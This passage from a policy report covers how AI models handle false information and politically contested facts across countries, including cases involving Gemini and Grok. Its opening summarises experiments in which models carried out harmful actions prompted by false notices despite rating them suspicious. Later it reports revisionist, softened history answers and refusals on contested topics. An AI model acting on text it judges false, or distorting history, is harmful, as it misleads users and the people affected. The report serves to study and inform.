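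A model's credibility ratings and tool calls are separate outputs, so post-training can improve its judgement of suspicious text without teaching it to let that judgement override a user's instruction. The experiments support this explanation. When users only forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, though correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by about one point but reduced harmful actions by less than five percentage points.

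Under many laws on false information, a person who passes on a notice they believe is false could meet the knowledge requirement. None of the laws described so far treats a model's rating as knowledge, but a stored rating might help a claimant argue that the company had reason to doubt the notice, especially if the company had seen the model ignore such ratings before.

Asking for the rating also made the models safer. Without that question, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. A safety test that asks for a rating first may therefore overstate how well a model resists misinformation in ordinary use. Warning the models helped four of the five, but Gemini then carried out only about half of the legitimate requests.

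Kanaan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, then tested them on 204 cases adapted from real scam texts and fact-checked claims. When the models had to give a rating first, Llama's rate of harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% and Gemma's from 87% to 16%. Without the rating question, the trained Llama still carried out 71% of the attacks.

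## Where governments and publics disagree about what is true

Before researchers can test models on false claims, someone has to decide which claims are false. This is easy for a scam text from a fake bank but harder when a government disputes the answer. Many of these disputes are only partly about evidence.

### Four kinds of disagreement

| Kind | Example | What evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
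| A settled fact that a state denies or conceals | Did Chinese soldiers kill protesters in Beijing in June 1989? | Whether it happened |
| A dispute over status or naming | Does Crimea belong to Ukraine or Russia? | Who controls it, and what other states recognise |
| A scientific question that is open, or that experts have reconsidered | Where did Covid-19 come from? | In principle, everything |
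| A value judgement presented as fact | Is Narendra Modi a fascist? | What Modi has done, but not whether he deserves the label |

A single question can involve facts, law and politics. It is a fact that Taiwan has its own elected government and army, and that the People's Republic of China has never governed it. Whether this makes Taiwan a country is a legal and political question that depends on how much formal recognition a state needs.

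Status disputes also turn up in tests of factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a benchmark with answers from Wikidata, a public database. Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam, though China and the Philippines also claim it. The researchers could drop such questions or keep Wikidata's answer with a caveat. Otherwise, a model could lose a point for naming another claimant.

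### Five possible responses

| Response | Gains | Loses | Likely objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the best-supported answer | Accuracy | Access to countries that forbid the answer | China on 1989, Russia on Crimea |
| Attribute rival positions | Fairness in a real dispute | Clarity, if the fact is settled | China on 1989, India on Modi |
| Follow local law | Permission to operate | A common set of facts for all users | Ukraine, if users in Russia are told that Crimea is Russian |
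| Refuse | No false statement | The information | The US, for models it buys |
| Answer with a notice that law restricts part of the reply | Users know that something is missing | The missing part | China, because the notice reveals the censorship |

How good each response is depends on the kind of disagreement.

The best-supported account is that Chinese troops shot unarmed civilians in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989 and the following morning, killing at least several hundred. Estimates go as high as several thousand, so the model should state plainly that the killings happened and say that the number is uncertain. If it only attributes claims, as in "Human rights groups describe a massacre, while the government describes the suppression of a riot", it makes the shooting sound like a matter of opinion. The model could instead state what happened and then report how the government justifies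 it, but China would object to that as well.

Following Chinese law would keep the service online in China, but users would get a false or empty account. Refusing is less misleading, and the Chinese standard permits it if the provider has put the question in its bank of questions the model must refuse. A notice that the answer is being withheld would be more honest than a bare refusal, but the Chinese government would probably not tolerate it because users would learn that there is something to look up elsewhere.

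A softened account is harder to notice than any of these. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and found that they failed mainly by writing fluent, authoritative prose that toned down or left out the worst facts. Depending on the model, 10.6% to 31.6% of answers were revisionist at baseline, and 80.7% to 96.9% were revisionist when the prompt explicitly asked for revisionism. An operator who wanted a patriotic version of history might therefore only need to add a line to the system prompt.

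Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014. That March, the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to uphold Ukraine's territorial integrity. Attributing claims to their sources suits this question better, because legal status depends partly on what states recognise. Russia would object to the word "occupies", but a good answer would be that Russia occupies and administers Crimea, while the General Assembly regards it as part of Ukraine.

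An answer that quotes both sides can still leave out facts the reader needs. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media, compares coverage of Crimea's 2014 referendum on joining Russia. Russian outlets reported 96.77% support, and Ukrainian ones described the vote as a violation of international law. The reports don't contradict each other, since officials can announce any result in an illegal vote. A reader also needs to know that Russian forces already controlled Crimea when people voted.

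If the developer followed local law, users in Moscow and Kyiv would get different answers about Crimea's status. The developer would also have to decide which answer to show in Crimea, and either choice would favor one side. Refusing to answer would avoid offending Russia but would be useless to a traveller who needs to know whose border rules apply. If Russian law kept the model from mentioning the occupation, a notice that the answer was legally restricted would help Russian users.

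**The origin of Covid-19.** In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. The best-supported answer therefore leaves the origin uncertain. A model gives nearly the same answer if it attributes each rival position to those who hold it and explains how strong the evidence for each is.

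Governments have been less cautious. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19, and the Chinese government issued a white paper suggesting that the virus may have appeared earlier in the United States. An answer that the origin is uncertain matches neither account, but the White House's own procurement memorandum calls for such an answer when the evidence is incomplete.

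No law described so far prescribes an answer on the virus's origin, though a Chinese provider might treat the theory that it came from a laboratory as harmful to the national image. Outside China, providers would usually have no legal restriction to tell users about. Refusing to discuss the origin would be a poor choice because experts may change their minds. In February 2021, Facebook banned claims that the virus was man-made, then lifted the ban that May. A model trained during those months to refuse the subject would have kept refusing until someone retrained it.

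**Whether a leader is a fascist.** Scholars define fascism in different ways, and the word is also an insult, so neither yes nor no is the best-supported answer. A model can compare a leader's record with the main definitions, report who uses the label and who rejects it, or decline to judge any living leader. Declining is even-handed if the model does it for every leader, but it doesn't help a student preparing for a debate. Where insulting the president is a crime, a model that follows local law would protect the official the user is asking about. A notice about the legal restriction would at least tell the user why criticism is missing.

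### Gemini's answer about Modi

When asked in February 2024 whether Modi was a fascist, Gemini attributed the claim to others. It replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. It gave three grounds for the accusation, including violence against religious minorities.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior technology minister, called Gemini's answer a direct violation of Rule 3(1)(b) of India's internet rules and of several unnamed provisions of the criminal code. That rule then included the fact-check provision that the Bombay High Court later struck down, but no official fact-check had found the answer false. PTI's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024) reports that the minister was responding to a journalist who had complained that Gemini was biased because it gave no clear answer to a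 similar question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

That complaint had some merit. Gemini's sentence about Modi was probably accurate, since some experts had made the accusation, but giving an accurate answer about one leader and evading a question about another can still be unequal treatment. Google replied that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics and that it had worked to address the issue. A few weeks later, it restricted election questions in India. FIRE, an American free-speech group, reports in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* that Gemini's factual answers about Modi stayed restricted for much of 2024. The Internet Governance Project notes that the government also issued an advisory warning AI platforms not to permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. Google could have fixed the inconsistency by answering the question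 about Trump in the same way, but it restricted more answers instead.

### Grok in Turkey and France

On 9 July 2025 a criminal court in Ankara blocked about 50 of Grok's posts on X. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the posts were blocked for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison under Turkish law, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. The court didn't rely on Turkey's 2022 law against false information, under which prosecutors had opened at least 93 investigations by March 2025. A statement on Grok's account responded that xAI "trains a model that only seeks the truth", but the complaint was that the posts were insulting, whether or not they were true.

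Grok remained available in Turkey. In September a court ordered its whole X account blocked, this time to protect national security and public order. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, reported that the order had not yet been applied.

The French case does involve a false statement. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus "rather than for mass executions". The post had a million views within two days, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Grok later posted that the claim was wrong and pointed to the historical evidence. When the Associated Press tested it, its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate.

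Prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* that police searched the company's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 and that X denied any wrongdoing. Elon Musk did not attend an interview on 20 April. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced that investigating judges would take over the case. The office asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that can lead to a trial.

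Most of the nine suspected offences concern sexual images or data. The last is contesting a crime against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok" in the translation Hendrix provides. That wording describes Grok as a means but does not identify the person or company that contested the crime. The judges may have to decide whether the offence requires that someone knew what Grok would write, which legislators did not anticipate when they wrote laws against Holocaust denial.

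| Case | Legal category | Was falsity the complaint? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, February 2024 | Platform rules and unnamed criminal provisions | No, mainly bias | Google restricted election questions |
| Turkey, July 2025 | Insult | No | Court blocked about 50 posts |
| Turkey, September 2025 | National security and public order | Not according to the reports | Court ordered an account block |
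| France, November 2025 to May 2026 | Contesting a crime against humanity | Partly, but only for crimes the law protects from denial | Investigating judges took over |

None of these governments relied on a general ban on false information. A more accurate model would have avoided the French case, but might not have avoided the Turkish or Indian ones.

### The same dispute in two languages

A model may give opposing sides of a dispute different answers even if no government has asked for this. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) found that models answered questions about disputed territories differently depending on the language, and called this "geopolitical bias".

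Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, put 24 political questions to nine models. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, they also asked seven of the models in both languages. The models switched sides in 36.7% of these cases, or 18 of 49. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish.

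Answers about Crimea were more stable. Eight of the nine models answered that it belonged to Ukraine, and seven never changed sides under any of the methods Alali and colleagues tried. DeepSeek consistently gave pro-Beijing answers on Tibet and the South China Sea. One model, o3-mini, stayed neutral on Kashmir when asked directly but took a side under every other way of asking. Many of the prompts ended with the two countries' names in brackets, which encourages models to choose one, so the study probably overstates how often they take sides in ordinary conversation.

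Open questions give a milder result. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. Only 4.6% of the 75,896 answers named one inventor as settled fact and left out the rivals. But the language affected which inventors the models mentioned. Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85% of Russian answers about radio and roughly half of those in other languages. Guglielmo Marconi appeared in nearly all answers in every language. No law requires a chatbot to mention Popov, so the text available in each language is a more likely cause.

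The developer's country matters too. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, found that the language of the question had more influence on answers about simple national facts, but the model's origin mattered more on four East Asian disputes, including the one over the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. The models they tested were mostly small and are now old. Still, these studies make it doubtful that one model offered worldwide would give everyone the same answer.

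### Do the obligations contradict each other?

Two rules contradict each other on a question if no answer satisfies both. Let Aᵢ(q) be the set of answers to question q that country i accepts. One model can comply everywhere only if, for every question,

A₁(q) ∩ A₂(q) ∩ … ∩ Aₙ(q) ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one answer is in every country's set.

If every country's rules were bans, a model could always comply with all of them by refusing to answer. India and Pakistan, for example, each restrict maps that depart from their own official borders. No map of Kashmir can satisfy both, but a model that draws no map complies with both. Rules strictly contradict each other only if at least one of them requires the model to answer. China's standard does this by limiting wrongful refusals to 5%, and the draft US contract clause does it by banning refusals based on a vendor's own policies.

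China's "mainstream perception", American "truth-seeking" and the EU's risk duties allow the same answer to most questions, including whether vaccines cause autism (they don't). On the 1989 killings in Beijing, however, no answer satisfies both China and the United States, because a Chinese service must refuse or give an account that officials accept, while a model sold to an American agency has to be historically accurate and, under the draft clause, could not refuse because of company policy. The EU doesn't prescribe answers to individual questions, but a very large service that systematically omitted the killings would have to assess the effect on freedom of expression and information.

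An accurate global model might do better on China's tests than expected. At least 400 of the 2,000 questions in the minimum question bank, or 20%, concern core values. A model could give forbidden answers to half of these and still reach the 90% mark, if the questions drawn were representative of the bank and it made no other mistakes. It would still fail the must-refuse test, and even passing would not make a forbidden answer legal.

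American and European duties push developers in different directions but mostly don't contradict each other. The Federal Trade Commission objects to hidden changes, so a developer that adjusts its model for European elections could meet both sets of duties by telling American users about the adjustment, although a prominent notice about European rules might deter some customers.

The contradiction with China arises only if a company chooses to use the same model for the Chinese public and for American agencies. No law described so far requires it to do so.

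### Where separate versions help

Companies can offer separate versions of a model for different countries when a rule concerns conduct within a country and the service can tell where its users are, as with Brazil's ban on recommending candidates. They can also vary maps by country, as Google has long done by showing users in India different borders from those it shows elsewhere. A Chinese version needs different model weights as well as a filter.

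Country-specific versions work less well for Grok's replies on X, which people in many countries can read at once. X can hide a post in Turkey, as a court there required, but only after someone has found it. Separate versions also don't settle which answer to show in occupied territory, or protect people who download a model trained to follow another country's rules. A Chinese version that won't discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989 solves the company's legal problem but leaves Chinese users without the answer.

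A model adapted for one country may not reflect that country's view. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models built from it: Lapa, tuned for Ukrainian users; Saiga, tuned for Russian users; and MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute made for Ukraine. For ten contested wartime claims, such as that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", they asked each model to rate the probability of the internationally accepted position and of the Russian state's alternative. When prompted in Russian with detailed instructions, Saiga gave the accepted position 78% on average, MamayLM 77.5%, Gemma 70% and Lapa only 50.5%. On the "Nazi regime" claim, Saiga gave it 95% and Lapa 30%. The two models listed much the same facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate history.

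The percentages are a crude measure. Gemma once wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, then gave that position 35%. On Crimea, all four models gave the accepted position exactly 75% in Russian, and two produced identical text. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the amount of legal documentation, but the models' shared origin seems a simpler explanation. Even so, a ministry that orders a national version would be unwise to assume that training on local text will make the model favor local positions.

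### One standard of evidence or local choice?

The argument for a single global standard is that the evidence about an event is the same in every country. If the army shot civilians in Beijing, that is as true for a student in Shanghai as for one in Seoul. A common standard would also make interference easier to detect, since any difference between countries would need an explanation. The Oversight Board cites the UN's guiding principles on business, under which companies facing conflicting requirements should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights".

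Critics can reply that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, would be the ones applying the standard at present. Their models learn from unequal records, so Marconi's fame in every language doesn't prove that he has the better claim to radio. Experts also change their minds, as they did over Covid-19. These objections count more against a fixed list of correct conclusions than against a common method, in which a model cites its sources, states how certain the evidence is and lets people challenge errors. But even a good method can't decide who ought to own Crimea or whether a leader deserves to be called a fascist.

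Supporters of local choice argue that France and Germany banned Holocaust denial through elected parliaments, for historical reasons that an American company has no standing to overrule. Many people also want limits on AI. FIRE's article describes a survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech, in which fewer than half of respondents in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag. In every country except Taiwan, the most popular option was regulation by both governments and companies. The article's writer, who runs The Future of Free Speech, opposes such limits, so the think tank had no incentive to find support for them.

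But disliking insults to the flag is not the same as asking for false history. A parliament can restrict what people publish about a shooting, but that doesn't change whether soldiers fired. People who want regulation may also distrust the regulator. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government would use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. The democratic argument doesn't support China's rules, because Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who write them. It is also weak when the government objecting to an answer is defending its own leader. Erdoğan was among the people Grok had insulted, and India's minister complained about the answer on Modi eight weeks before voting began in the election in which he sought another term.
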